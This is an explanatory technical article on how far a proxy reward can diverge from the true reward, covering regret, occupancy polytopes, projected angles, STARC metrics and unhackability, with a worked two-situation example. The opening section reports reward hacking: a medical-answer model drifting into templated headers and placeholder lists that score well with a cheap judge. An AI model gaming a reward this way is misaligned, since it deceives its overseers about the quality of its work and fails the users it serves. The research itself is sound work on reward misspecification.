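# How far a proxy reward can stray from the true reward: bounds on regret and on when true reward starts to fall

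## Proxy rewards, regret and policies as points in space

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts, a reward function scores the outcome, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to earn higher scores. For most complex tasks, nobody can write down a reward function that captures everything the designers want, so the designers optimise a substitute called the proxy reward. This may be a hand-written formula, a list of criteria or a second model trained to imitate human judgements. The true reward is the function that would express what the designers want, and it is usually unknown.

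A proxy can agree with the true reward on ordinary behaviour and disagree with it on the behaviour that training eventually produces. The economist Charles Goodhart made the general point, in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. This observation, now called Goodhart's law, does not predict how large the damage will be or when it will start. Mathematical work on reinforcement learning tries to derive both from a measured difference between the proxy and the true reward.

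In a clear example of this pattern, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, to answer medical questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. A cheap model, gpt-4o-mini, judged which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted fraction met. Every 20 training steps, the researchers also graded the model on a separate medical benchmark, once with the cheap judge and once with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that costs 20 times as much and had no influence on training. Both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the cheap judge's score kept climbing to 72%. The same training method did more damage on science questions, where the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. Late in training,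 the answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, which satisfy criteria about structure but add little content.

The stronger judge is itself a language model, so its score only approximates the true reward. Yang and colleagues argue that a constant bias in that judge would shift its whole curve up or down, but could not make it fall while the other curve rises. This is right for a constant bias, but the judge's errors could also change as the model changes. The template-like answers are better evidence that quality really fell.

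True reward can fall even when the proxy does not rise. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons from training language models, describes a search agent whose reward gave partial credit for answers close to the correct one. The reward stayed at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

Not every imperfect proxy causes harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant still ranks outputs perfectly, even though all its values are wrong. Drawing on an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, the same paper lists four ways the true reward can change as optimisation proceeds: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, an immediate decline, and a decline followed by a recovery. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) estimated how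 often the rise followed by a fall occurs in small simulated environments. They drew pairs of random reward functions, blended each pair to create proxies at varying distances from the true reward, and trained on each proxy with increasing intensity. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 runs. That frequency depends on how they drew the rewards and isn't an estimate for real training projects, but it shows that the effect can occur without a specially contrived proxy.

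Anyone who has to optimise a proxy would therefore like to know how much true reward could be lost and at what point further optimisation starts to lower the true reward. Checking the proxy against a test set answers neither question, because optimisation changes the system's behaviour and so takes it away from the test data. Optimising the proxy and then looking at the result answers both, but it takes a lot of resources and gives the answers too late, after the optimisation has been done.

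### Return, regret and optimisation pressure

The standard model of a reinforcement learning task is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, which are the situations the system can be in, and a set of actions. A transition function gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and an initial distribution μ gives the probability of starting in each state. The reward function R assigns a number R(s, a) to taking action a in state s. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later rewards, so a reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γᵗ. The results below assume finitely many states and actions.

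A policy, written π, is a rule for behaving. For every state it gives a probability for each action. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state; any other policy randomises somewhere. The return of a policy is the discounted sum of rewards that it collects on average:

J(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Every reward function has its own J. A policy's true return is its return under the true reward, and its proxy return is its return under the proxy. Training uses only the proxy return.

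Regret is the true return lost by using one policy instead of a better one. In the most familiar case, the policy that is best under the proxy is used instead of the one that is best under the true reward. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), a paper on measuring the distance between reward functions, uses a wider definition. It considers every pair of policies π₁ and π₂ where π₂ has at least as high a proxy return as π₁, so someone who can see only the proxy has no reason to object to a switch from π₁ to π₂. The regret of the switch is J(π₁) − J(π₂), where J is the true return, and the worst-case regret is the largest value of this difference over all such pairs.

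The wider notion is useful because training may begin from any policy and may stop well short of the proxy's optimum. A bound on worst-case regret covers all these cases, but it is pessimistic, since an actual training run may come nowhere near the worst pair.

Skalse and colleagues also compare regret with the range of the true return, which is the gap in return between the best and worst achievable policies. Multiplying a reward function by ten multiplies every regret by ten without changing which policies are better, so we can't tell what share of the available return a regret of 5 represents unless we know the range. If the range is barely above 5, a regret of 5 is close to a total loss.

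The question of when the loss begins needs a further quantity, optimisation pressure, which expresses how far a policy has moved towards the optimum of the proxy. There are several ways to put a number on it:

- In a training run such as the medical one, the number of training steps serves as a rough measure.
- Karwowski and colleagues add a bonus for random behaviour to the proxy reward, with a weight α, and define the pressure as e^(−α). With no pressure the policy chooses uniformly at random, and with full pressure it is optimal for the proxy.
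- For language models, the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard gauge of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, allow the trained model a divergence of at most K from the model it started as, and treat K as the pressure.

The model or policy from which optimisation starts is the reference policy.

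The Goodhart effect is when the true return first rises and then falls as pressure on the proxy grows. The onset is the pressure at which the true return peaks. In the medical run, the onset was at about step 240. Aouad and colleagues write it as a budget K*, beyond which the true reward decreases. Karwowski and colleagues rescale returns so that the worst policy has 0 and the best has 1, then measure the size of the effect as the drop from the peak true return to the true return at full pressure.

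One theoretical result suggests that a useful range of pressure exists fairly generally. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) studies an abstract agent that maximises a proxy carrying a limited amount of information about the true reward. If the agent is capable enough, the outcome is catastrophic unless that amount of information is astronomical. Yet for any positive amount of information, however small, some proxy improves on the present level of true reward as long as the constraints on the agent are tight enough. The paper calls this second result Goldilocks' Law. It doesn't guarantee that the proxy a designer already has is a good one.

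### Policies as points, rewards as directions

Both questions become easier after a change of viewpoint. A policy is a rule, and its return depends on it in a complicated way, because an action taken now alters which states come up later. The occupancy measure of a policy absorbs this complication. It is a list of numbers, one for each combination of state and action, that records how often the policy takes that action in that state, with later occasions discounted:

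η(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s and aₜ = a)

If the process stops with probability 1 − γ after every step, then (1 − γ) · η(s, a) is the probability that the system's last step was to take action a in state s. Some papers, including *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic and Scherf, 2025), build the factor 1 − γ into the definition of η so that its values add up to one. Karwowski and colleagues leave it out, so their values add up to 1/(1 − γ). The choice changes only the scale of lengths in the geometry, but it matters when comparing bounds from different papers.

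The return now takes a very simple form. By definition it is the sum, over all time steps, of the discounted average reward at that step. The average reward at step t is the sum over all states and actions of the probability of that combination times its reward. Exchanging the order of the two sums gives:

J(π) = Σₜ γᵗ Σₛ,ₐ Pr(sₜ = s and aₜ = a) · R(s, a) = Σₛ,ₐ η(s, a) · R(s, a) = η · R

The last expression is a dot product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The environment's dynamics enter only through η, and the reward enters only through R. If we treat both lists as vectors, a policy is a point in a space with one axis for every state–action pair, and a reward function gives a direction in that space. The return is how far the point lies along that direction, multiplied by the length of the reward vector. Policies with equal return lie on a flat sheet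 at right angles to the reward vector.

Not every point in the space belongs to a policy. The entries of an occupancy measure cannot be negative, and they have to respect the way the environment moves from state to state. For every state s′, the discounted frequency of being there must equal the probability of starting there plus the discounted flow into it from all states:

Σₐ η(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ Pr(s′ | s, a) · η(s, a)

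These are linear equations, one per state. Conversely, any list of non-negative numbers that satisfies them is the occupancy measure of some policy. That policy takes action a in state s with probability η(s, a) / Σₐ′ η(s, a′), which is the entry for that state and action divided by the total for the state. If the policy never visits a state, the total is zero and the choice of action there doesn't affect the return.

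These linear equations and inequalities define a body with flat faces, called the occupancy polytope. It is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, so any weighted average of two achievable occupancy measures is also achievable. With |S| states and |A| actions, the surrounding space has |S||A| dimensions. The flow equations remove one dimension per state, so the polytope has at most |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions.

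The corners of the polytope are the occupancy measures of the deterministic policies. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that each deterministic policy sits at a corner, meaning a point that is not a blend of two other points in the polytope. Suppose a deterministic policy's occupancy measure were a blend of those of two other policies. Neither policy could ever take an action that the deterministic policy avoids, because the blend would then give that action some weight. Both would therefore act exactly like the deterministic policy in every state they reach, so all three occupancy measures would be the same point.

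Karwowski and colleagues prove that every point in the body is a weighted average of these corners. They start with a randomising policy and pick a deterministic policy that uses only actions the randomising policy also uses. From the randomising policy's occupancy measure, they subtract as large a multiple of the deterministic policy's as possible without making any entry negative. At least one entry drops to zero, and the remainder, rescaled, is the occupancy measure of a policy that randomises over fewer actions. Repeating this until no randomness is left expresses the original occupancy measure as a weighted average of those of deterministic policies. The same holds for tasks that end after a fixed number of steps, and *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (2026) gives the equations for that case.

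The best policy for a given reward is the point of the polytope that lies furthest in the direction of the reward vector. Finding it means maximising a linear function subject to linear constraints, which is a linear programme, and reliable algorithms for these have existed for decades. A linear function on a polytope always attains its maximum at a corner (if two corners tie, so does every point between them), so some deterministic policy is always optimal.

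The true reward and the proxy are two directions in the same space, and the polytope is the same for both because it depends only on the environment. Optimising the proxy instead of the true reward changes the direction of the search. A small change in direction may leave the same corner optimal, in which case fully optimising the proxy loses no true reward. A slightly larger change can make a different corner optimal, and the loss then depends on where that corner lies. The Goodhart effect concerns the path that optimisation takes through the polytope to the corner.

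The polytope describes what is achievable and the value of each achievable policy, but it does not guarantee that a training algorithm will reach the optimum. The number of corners can reach |A| to the power |S|, so a task with 20 states and 4 actions can have about a trillion. Modern systems also adjust the parameters of a neural network instead of searching the polytope directly. Milosevic and Scherf note that the mapping from those parameters to the occupancy measure is highly non-convex, so training may settle on a policy that is only locally optimal.

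### An example with two situations

A very small task illustrates all of this. The system faces one situation, takes one action, and the task ends. The situation is A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, and each has two actions, 1 and 2. Language-model training often has the same form, with prompts as situations and responses as actions. Aouad and colleagues, for example, describe a model as a rule that assigns to each prompt a distribution over responses. Situation A could stand for a common type of prompt and B for a rare one.

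Let p be the probability that a policy takes action 1 in situation A, and q the probability that it takes action 1 in situation B. There is only one step, so discounting plays no role and the occupancy measure simply lists how often each of the four combinations occurs:

η = ( 0.9p, 0.9(1 − p), 0.1q, 0.1(1 − q) )

in the order A1, A2, B1, B2. The dot product with a reward vector, after collecting terms, is:

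J = 0.9 R(A, 2) + 0.1 R(B, 2) + 0.9p · [R(A, 1) − R(A, 2)] + 0.1q · [R(B, 1) − R(B, 2)]

The first two terms are the same for every policy, so only the two differences in square brackets affect how policies compare. Each difference is the advantage of action 1 over action 2 in one situation, and these two numbers are enough to describe a reward function. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume action 2 always earns zero, so the first two terms are zero.

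The space has four axes, but the polytope has only 2 × (2 − 1) = 2 dimensions. Raising p from 0 to 1 moves the occupancy measure by (0.9, −0.9, 0, 0), a step of length √(0.81 + 0.81) = 0.9√2, or about 1.27. Raising q from 0 to 1 moves it by (0, 0, 0.1, −0.1), a step of length 0.1√2, or about 0.14. The dot product of the two steps is zero, so they are at right angles and the polytope is a rectangle with sides 0.9√2 and 0.1√2, nine times as long as it is wide. Its four corners are the four deterministic policies, and the policy that chooses at random is at the centre.

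Now let the true advantages be (1, 1): action 1 is better than action 2 by the same amount in both situations. Consider two proxies. Proxy P has advantages (−0.1, 1). It is right about situation B and slightly wrong about situation A, where it gives action 2 a small edge. Proxy Q has advantages (1, −0.1), which makes it right about A and slightly wrong about B. The returns are

- true return: 0.9p + 0.1q
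- return under P: −0.09p + 0.1q
- return under Q: 0.9p − 0.01q

and at the corners and the centre of the rectangle they have these values:

| Policy | p, q | True return | Return under P | Return under Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 in both situations | 1, 1 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| Action 1 in A only | 1, 0 | 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.9 |
| Action 1 in B only | 0, 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Action 2 in both situations | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
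| Random choice | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.445 |

The best policy under the true reward takes action 1 in every state and earns 1.0, while the worst earns 0. The range of the true return is therefore 1.0, so regret in this example is already a fraction of that range.

Proxy P reaches its maximum of 0.1 at the corner where the policy takes action 2 in A and action 1 in B. The true return there is also 0.1, so fully optimising P loses 0.9 of the available 1.0. This policy is worse than choosing at random, even though the proxy return rose from 0.005 to 0.1 during optimisation. Proxy Q reaches its maximum of 0.9 at the opposite corner, with action 1 in A and action 2 in B. The true return there is also 0.9, so the loss is 0.1. Worst-case regret is the largest loss over all pairs of policies that the proxy would permit, so it is at least 0.9 for P and at least 0.1 for Q.

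The two proxies consist of the same two numbers in a different order. As pairs of advantages, they are equally far from (1, 1) and make the same angle with it, but optimising P leads to nine times as much regret as optimising Q.

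## The angle between two reward functions

The distance between two reward vectors is a misleading measure of how much they differ. In the example with situations A and B, the true reward is the vector (1, 0, 1, 0), in the order A1, A2, B1, B2. Doubling it to (2, 0, 2, 0) leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so optimising the doubled reward loses no return, even though the two vectors are √2, or about 1.41, apart. Proxy P, the vector (−0.1, 0, 1, 0), is only 1.1 away from the true reward, but optimising it loses 0.9 of the available return of 1.0.

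Distance can also greatly understate how much two rewards differ. If we multiply the true reward by 0.01 and by −0.01, the results are about 0.03 apart, but the best policy under one is the worst policy under the other. The STARC paper notes that rewards can be arbitrarily far apart even when they rank policies identically, and arbitrarily close even when their rankings are opposite.

A useful measure has to ignore every difference between rewards that doesn't affect how policies compare. Three kinds of change have no such effect.

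### Changes that leave the ranking intact

The simplest is positive scaling, which multiplies the whole reward function by a positive number c:

R′(s, a, s′) = c · R(s, a, s′)

Here the reward may depend on the next state s′ as well as on the state and action. The doubled reward above is an example with c = 2.

Potential shaping is less obvious. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced it in 1999 as a way to give a learning system extra hints without changing which policies are optimal. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called the potential, to every state, and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward:

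R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along any path through the environment, all the added terms cancel except −Φ(s₀). For example, the first step adds γΦ(s₁), and the second step, which is weighted by γ, subtracts the same amount. Because −Φ(s₀) depends on the starting state and not on the policy, shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount.

Suppose a robot has to reach a charging dock, the discount factor is 0.9, and the potential is 0 far from the dock and 1 close to it. Moving closer earns a bonus of 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. Moving away again brings a penalty of 1, which is discounted to 0.9 because it comes one step later, so the round trip earns nothing. If the designer gave the bonus without the penalty, the robot could collect reward forever by moving back and forth.

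A constant potential adds the same amount to every reward, so adding a constant is a special case of shaping. In the example with A and B, the task ends after one action. Shaping can add any amount to both actions in A and, independently, any amount to both actions in B, so only the advantages of action 1 over action 2 matter.

The remaining change, redistribution over next states, applies when the reward depends on where an action leads. It moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average fixed:

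E[ R′(s, a, s′) ] = E[ R(s, a, s′) ] for every state s and action a

The average runs over the next state s′. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, a reward of 1 in both is equivalent to a reward of 2 in one and 0 in the other. Redistribution can also change the reward for impossible transitions arbitrarily, since that reward never affects any policy's return.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that two rewards rank all policies alike exactly when some combination of scaling, shaping and redistribution turns one into the other.

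This equivalence, and any comparison of rewards that relies on it, holds only for a particular environment. Scaling and shaping preserve the ranking whatever the transition probabilities are, but whether redistribution does depends on them. Skalse and Abate give the example of an agent on a slippery grid. When it tries to go right, it moves right, diagonally up-right or diagonally down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. One reward could be 1 for each of these three moves. Another could be −1 for moving exactly right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. If both reverse the signs for moves to the left and are zero for moves straight up or down, they are equivalent on the slippery grid. If the grid stops being slippery, the first rewards going right and the second rewards going left.

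Two rewards can also share a best policy without ranking all policies the same way. In the running example, suppose the proxy has advantages (0.1, 1). Both are positive, so the best policy under either the proxy or the true reward takes action 1 everywhere, and fully optimising the proxy is harmless. But "action 1 in A only" has a proxy return of 0.09 and a true return of 0.9, while "action 1 in B only" has a return of 0.1 under both. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore raises the proxy return by 0.01 and lowers the true return by 0.8.

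### The projected reward and the projected angle

The occupancy polytope gives a single operation that removes shaping. If d is the difference between two policies' occupancy measures, their returns differ by d · R, so a reward vector affects the comparison of policies only through its components along such differences.

Every occupancy measure η satisfies the flow equations Aη = μ, where the matrix A has one row for each state. Subtracting these equations for two policies gives Ad = 0, where d is the difference between their occupancy measures. The solutions form a flat space through the origin, parallel to the polytope, which contains every direction in which two occupancy measures can differ.

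The projected reward is the part of the reward vector that lies in this space. Standard linear algebra gives a formula for the matrix M that extracts it:

M = I − Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹A

where I is the identity matrix and Aᵀ is A with rows and columns exchanged. Karwowski and colleagues show that the part that M removes consists exactly of what potential shaping can add. If a reward depends on the next state, averaging over next states before the projection takes care of redistribution.

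The projected angle θ between a true reward R₀ and a proxy R₁ is then the ordinary angle between their projections:

cos θ = (MR₀ · MR₁) / (‖MR₀‖ ‖MR₁‖)

Scaling has no effect either, because an angle does not depend on the lengths of the vectors. The projected angle is one of the STARC metrics, a family of distances that remove irrelevant differences between rewards before comparing them. It ranges from 0 to 180 degrees, and at 180 degrees the proxy ranks all policies in the opposite order. A trivial reward, which gives every policy the same return, projects to the zero vector and so has no angle.

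Skalse and Abate correctly describe the projection as going onto the subspace parallel to the polytope. In their main text, Karwowski and colleagues instead describe it as going onto the polytope's span, which is the set of all weighted sums of occupancy measures, whatever the weights. This is a slip, since their appendix gives the formula above.

The two spaces differ because the entries of every occupancy measure add up to 1/(1 − γ), or to 1 in the running example, so the polytope doesn't pass through the origin. The span therefore has one extra dimension, which points from the origin towards the polytope. Adding a constant to every reward changes the reward vector's component along this dimension, even though it raises all returns equally.

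If we project onto the span, the angle between proxy P and the true reward is 59.6 degrees. Adding 10 to every entry of both vectors shrinks it to 2.7 degrees, although every comparison between policies stays the same. With the correct projection, adding 10 does not change the angle.

In the running example, the correct projection simply subtracts from each entry the average of the two rewards in its situation. The vectors become:

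- true reward: (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5), with length 1
- proxy P: (−0.05, 0.05, 0.5, −0.5), with length √0.505, or about 0.711
- proxy Q: (0.5, −0.5, −0.05, 0.05), with the same length

The dot product of the true reward with either proxy is 0.45, so the cosine is 0.45 / 0.711, or 0.633. Both proxies therefore lie 50.7 degrees from the true reward, even though their regrets differ by a factor of nine.

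The angle does not reflect this difference because it weights all directions equally, while the polytope is nine times as long in the direction of situation A, where P is wrong, as in the direction of situation B, where Q is wrong. Any bound on regret that uses only the angle must hold for the worse case.

### Why a zero angle means the same ranking

Two non-trivial rewards rank all policies the same way exactly when the angle between them is zero, but the angle gives little information about the size of a loss.

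If the angle is zero, the projected proxy is a positive multiple of the projected true reward. For any two policies, the difference in proxy return is then the same positive multiple of the difference in true return, so the two differences have the same sign or are both zero.

For the other half, suppose the angle is not zero. Let u₀ and u₁ be the projected true reward and the projected proxy, each rescaled to length 1, and consider the direction u₀ − u₁. Moving along it changes the true return in proportion to

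(u₀ − u₁) · u₀ = 1 − cos θ

which is positive, and the proxy return in proportion to

(u₀ − u₁) · u₁ = cos θ − 1

which is negative. Now start from the policy that chooses at random. If every state is reachable, this policy takes every action in every state with some positive frequency, so its occupancy measure lies in the interior of the polytope. A small enough step in any direction parallel to the polytope leads to another achievable occupancy measure. The step along u₀ − u₁ therefore leads to a real policy, which is better than random under the true reward and worse than random under the proxy.

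An even simpler step shows this for proxy P. Raising the probability of action 1 in situation A from 0.5 to 0.51 raises the true return from 0.5 to 0.509 and lowers the return under P from 0.005 to 0.0041. The same change in situation B raises the true return from 0.5 to 0.501 and lowers the return under Q from 0.445 to 0.4449.

### Proxies that never reverse a preference

Designers rarely expect a proxy to match the true reward exactly, but they may hope that it never ranks a worse policy above a better one. Such a proxy could still leave things out, and so give equal returns to two policies that differ in true return.

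In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two rewards hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that π′ has a higher return than π under one reward and a lower return under the other. Otherwise, the rewards are unhackable. A pair of policies that ties under either reward doesn't make the rewards hackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the true reward for cleaning each room is 1, but the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this proxy never reverses a preference. A proxy that rewards only the attic does reverse one, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth twice as much.

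Whether a proxy can ignore differences in value without becoming hackable also depends on the exact values. A proxy that gives 1 for every room is unhackable if the true values are 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, although they are worth only 2.5.

Even the successful proxies in this example fail once the robot can randomise. Under the proxy that leaves out the kitchen, cleaning the attic half the time and nothing otherwise has a return of 0.5, while always cleaning only the kitchen has a return of 0. Their true returns are 0.5 and 1, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. Because the proxy gives the kitchen no weight, it ranks any chance of cleaning the attic above cleaning the kitchen, even when that chance is small enough to make the true return lower.

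The theorem of Skalse, Howe and colleagues shows that this always happens. Over the set of all policies, including those that randomise, two non-trivial rewards can be unhackable only if they rank all policies identically. So a proxy that never reverses a preference is either equivalent to the true reward or gives every policy the same return, in which case it's useless as a guide. (If the true reward is itself trivial, no proxy can do any harm.)

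The geometric reason is the same as for the zero-angle result. Each point inside the polytope lies on a flat sheet of policies with equal true return and on another sheet of policies with equal proxy return. If the two sheets cross at an angle, they divide the neighbourhood of the point into four wedges. In one wedge both returns are higher than at the point, and in the opposite wedge both are lower. In the other two, one return is higher and the other is lower, so every policy there forms a reversed pair with the policy at the point. These reversals are avoided only if the sheets coincide and the two rewards rank policies identically. If the sheets coincide but the rewards rank policies in opposite order, every pair of policies with different returns is reversed.

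This argument needs only a small region of policies with room to move in every direction, so the theorem usually still holds when we exclude some policies. A good training algorithm should avoid bad policies, so we might consider only those whose return is within some margin of the best. The theorem holds however small that margin is. It also holds if we consider only nearly deterministic policies, which in every state take some action with probability at least 0.99. In the running example, raising the probability of action 1 in situation A from 0.99 to 1 still raises the true return and lowers the return under P.

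### When the set of policies is finite

The result changes if there are only finitely many policies to compare, such as all the deterministic ones. Each policy is then a single point in the polytope, and the wedges between the sheets may contain none of these points.

Suppose we start with a proxy equal to the true reward and slowly rotate it away. At first the policies keep their order. The first possible change is a tie between two policies with different true returns. The proxy is then no longer equivalent to the true reward, but it hasn't reversed the order of any two policies. Skalse, Howe and colleagues use this argument to prove that for every finite set of policies that includes at least two with different occupancy measures, there is a non-trivial unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward.

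This claim is slightly too broad as stated. If the set contains exactly two policies with different true returns, any non-trivial proxy ranks them either correctly or in reverse. The same problem arises whenever all the occupancy measures lie on one line. The rotation argument works if at least three of them form a triangle.

In the running example, rotating the proxy in one direction lowers its advantage in situation B until that advantage reaches zero, at an angle of 45 degrees. Rotating it in the other direction raises the advantage in B until "action 1 in A only" ties with "action 1 in B only", at advantages of (1, 9) and an angle of 38.7 degrees. Past either point, the proxy reverses the ranking of some pairs of deterministic policies.

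| Proxy advantages in A, B | Angle | Reverses a deterministic pair | Reverses a pair of any kind | True return lost at the proxy's optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 0° | no | no | 0 |
| 1, 9 | 38.7° | no | yes | 0 |
| 0.1, 1 | 39.3° | yes | yes | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 45° | no | yes | 0 or 0.1, depending on how the tie breaks |
| 1, −0.1 (proxy Q) | 50.7° | yes | yes | 0.1 |
| −0.1, 1 (proxy P) | 50.7° | yes | yes | 0.9 |

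The theorem about all policies is the relevant one for systems that randomise. Training usually passes through policies that randomise, and a language model that samples its responses also randomises when people use it. Although some deterministic policy is always optimal, checking only deterministic policies would leave these out.

### From a strict test to a matter of degree

Skalse, Howe and colleagues conclude from their theorem that a reward for a narrow task can't safely stand in for a reward that expresses broad human values, because the two will rank some policies in opposite order. They also conclude that rewards learned from data are almost certainly hackable and "so cannot be safely optimized". They recommend using learned rewards only to train a policy in a controlled setting, and validating the policy before deployment. They caution, however, that the definition their theorem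 relies on may be too strict.

Learned rewards are therefore almost certainly hackable, since a learned vector would have to point in exactly the right direction to avoid it. But optimising them isn't necessarily unsafe. A proxy with advantages (1, 0.99), for example, lies 0.3 degrees from the true reward. It is hackable, but switching policies without lowering the proxy return can reduce the true return by at most 0.001. The definition also classes P as hackable, though with P the loss can reach 0.9.

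The definition also counts reversals that training would be very unlikely to find. Skalse, Howe and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to wash dishes. A policy that solves climate change but leaves the dishes dirty would have a high true return and a low proxy return. Such a policy may exist, which would make the rewards hackable, but the robot is very unlikely to find it. A simple policy with a high true return and a low proxy return is more worrying, because training could reach it early, which would make the proxy look trustworthy, and then move on to worse policies.

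The paper suggests two ways to relax the test. One ignores reversals in which the true returns differ by less than some threshold ε. The other measures how many pairs of policies the proxy puts in the wrong order, which requires an assumption about which policies are likely to come up in training. Since almost every imperfect proxy fails the strict test, a useful guarantee must instead limit how much a reversal can reduce true return or how common reversals are.

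## How much regret a given angle allows

An angle confines worst-case regret to an interval, but proxies P and Q show that it can't determine regret. The upper end of the interval depends on the occupancy polytope's diameter D, the greatest distance between any two of its points. The lower end depends on B, the diameter of the largest ball that fits inside the polytope. The ball has as many dimensions as the polytope, so for the rectangle in the running example it is a disc.

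We derive both bounds here. Neither comes directly from the literature, although the main step of the lower bound follows a proof by Skalse and colleagues.

### The upper and lower bounds

Let d be the occupancy measure of policy 1 minus that of policy 2. Switching from policy 1 to policy 2 loses d · R₀ of true return, where R₀ is the true reward. Since d is parallel to the polytope, the loss also equals d · MR₀, where MR₀ is the projected reward. If policy 2 has at least as high a return under the proxy R₁, then d · R₁ ≤ 0, and so d · MR₁ ≤ 0 for the same reason.

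As before, let u₀ and u₁ be the projected true reward and the projected proxy, each rescaled to length 1. We can split u₀ into a part along u₁ and a part at right angles to it:

u₀ = cos θ · u₁ + sin θ · w

Here w is a direction of length 1, at right angles to u₁, along which the proxy return doesn't change. Taking the dot product with d gives:

d · u₀ = cos θ · (d · u₁) + sin θ · (d · w)

For angles up to 90 degrees, cos θ is zero or positive, while d · u₁ is zero or negative. The first term therefore can't add to the loss. In the second term, d · w is at most the length of d, which is at most D. Multiplying by the length of the projected true reward gives the upper bound:

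J₀(π₁) − J₀(π₂) ≤ sin θ · ‖MR₀‖ · D

This argument fails above 90 degrees, because cos θ is negative and the first term can add to the loss. A step directly against the true reward then raises the proxy return, so the only bound left is ‖MR₀‖ · D, without the sine factor.

For the lower bound, we need a pair of policies that loses a lot. Take the largest ball inside the polytope and pick the two points at opposite ends of it along w. Both points belong to real policies. Their difference is d = B · w, so d · u₁ = 0 and the two policies have the same proxy return. The true return differs by sin θ · ‖MR₀‖ · B. Combining the two results, for angles up to 90 degrees:

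sin θ · ‖MR₀‖ · B ≤ worst-case regret ≤ sin θ · ‖MR₀‖ · D

Both bounds are zero when the angle is zero. For small angles, the sine is nearly proportional to the angle, so halving the angle roughly halves both bounds.

### One angle, two very different losses

In the running example, the projected true reward has length 1 and the polytope is a rectangle with sides 0.9√2 and 0.1√2. Its diameter is the diagonal, √1.64 or about 1.281. The largest disc inside it has the short side as its diameter, about 0.141. Both proxies lie 50.7 degrees from the true reward, and the sine of that angle is 0.774. The bounds are therefore

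- lower: 0.774 × 1 × 0.141 = 0.109
- upper: 0.774 × 1 × 1.281 = 0.991

To find the actual worst pair, we look for the switch that lowers the true return most without lowering the proxy return. For both proxies, one such switch starts from the best policy, which takes action 1 in both situations.

| Proxy | New probability of action 1 in A, B | Proxy return before and after | True return before | True return after | Loss |
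|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0, 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Q | 89/90, 0 | 0.89 | 1.0 | 0.89 | 0.11 |

The worst-case regret is 0.99 for P and 0.11 for Q. These values are close to the two ends of the interval, so a tighter derivation couldn't narrow it by much.

The difference comes from the direction in which the proxy return stays constant. For P, this direction is 5.7 degrees from the long side of the rectangle and almost parallel to the diagonal, so a policy can move nearly the full diameter without changing its proxy return. For Q, it is 5.7 degrees from the short side, so a policy moving in that direction soon reaches the edge.

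To tell these two proxies apart, a designer would have to know which decisions the error affects and how much those decisions influence the occupancy measure. Measuring the angle more accurately would not help distinguish them.

### STARC metrics

The sine bounds use one way of comparing rewards. Skalse and colleagues prove similar bounds for all STARC (standardised reward comparison) metrics, each of which compares two rewards in three steps.

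The first step is canonicalisation, which replaces each reward by a standard representative of all the rewards that differ from it only by potential shaping and redistribution over next states. The function c that does this must be linear, it may change a reward only by shaping and redistribution, and it must give two rewards the same representative exactly when they differ only in those ways. The projection from the previous section qualifies, as Skalse and Abate prove. Another choice is value-adjusted levelling, which uses the values of states under some fixed policy π:

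c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[ R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γ V(S′) ]

V(s) is the average discounted reward that π collects from state s onwards. The average in the formula is over the next state S′. In the running example, if π chooses actions at random, the formula subtracts the average reward in each situation, which gives the same result as the projection. If π always takes action 2, which earns zero, the formula leaves the reward vectors unchanged.

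The second step, normalisation, divides the canonicalised reward by its size to remove positive scaling. The size can be the ordinary length of the vector or any other norm, meaning a measure of size that doubles when the vector doubles and obeys the triangle inequality. The range of the return, from the worst policy to the best, is also a norm on canonicalised rewards. A trivial reward has size zero, so it is left at zero.

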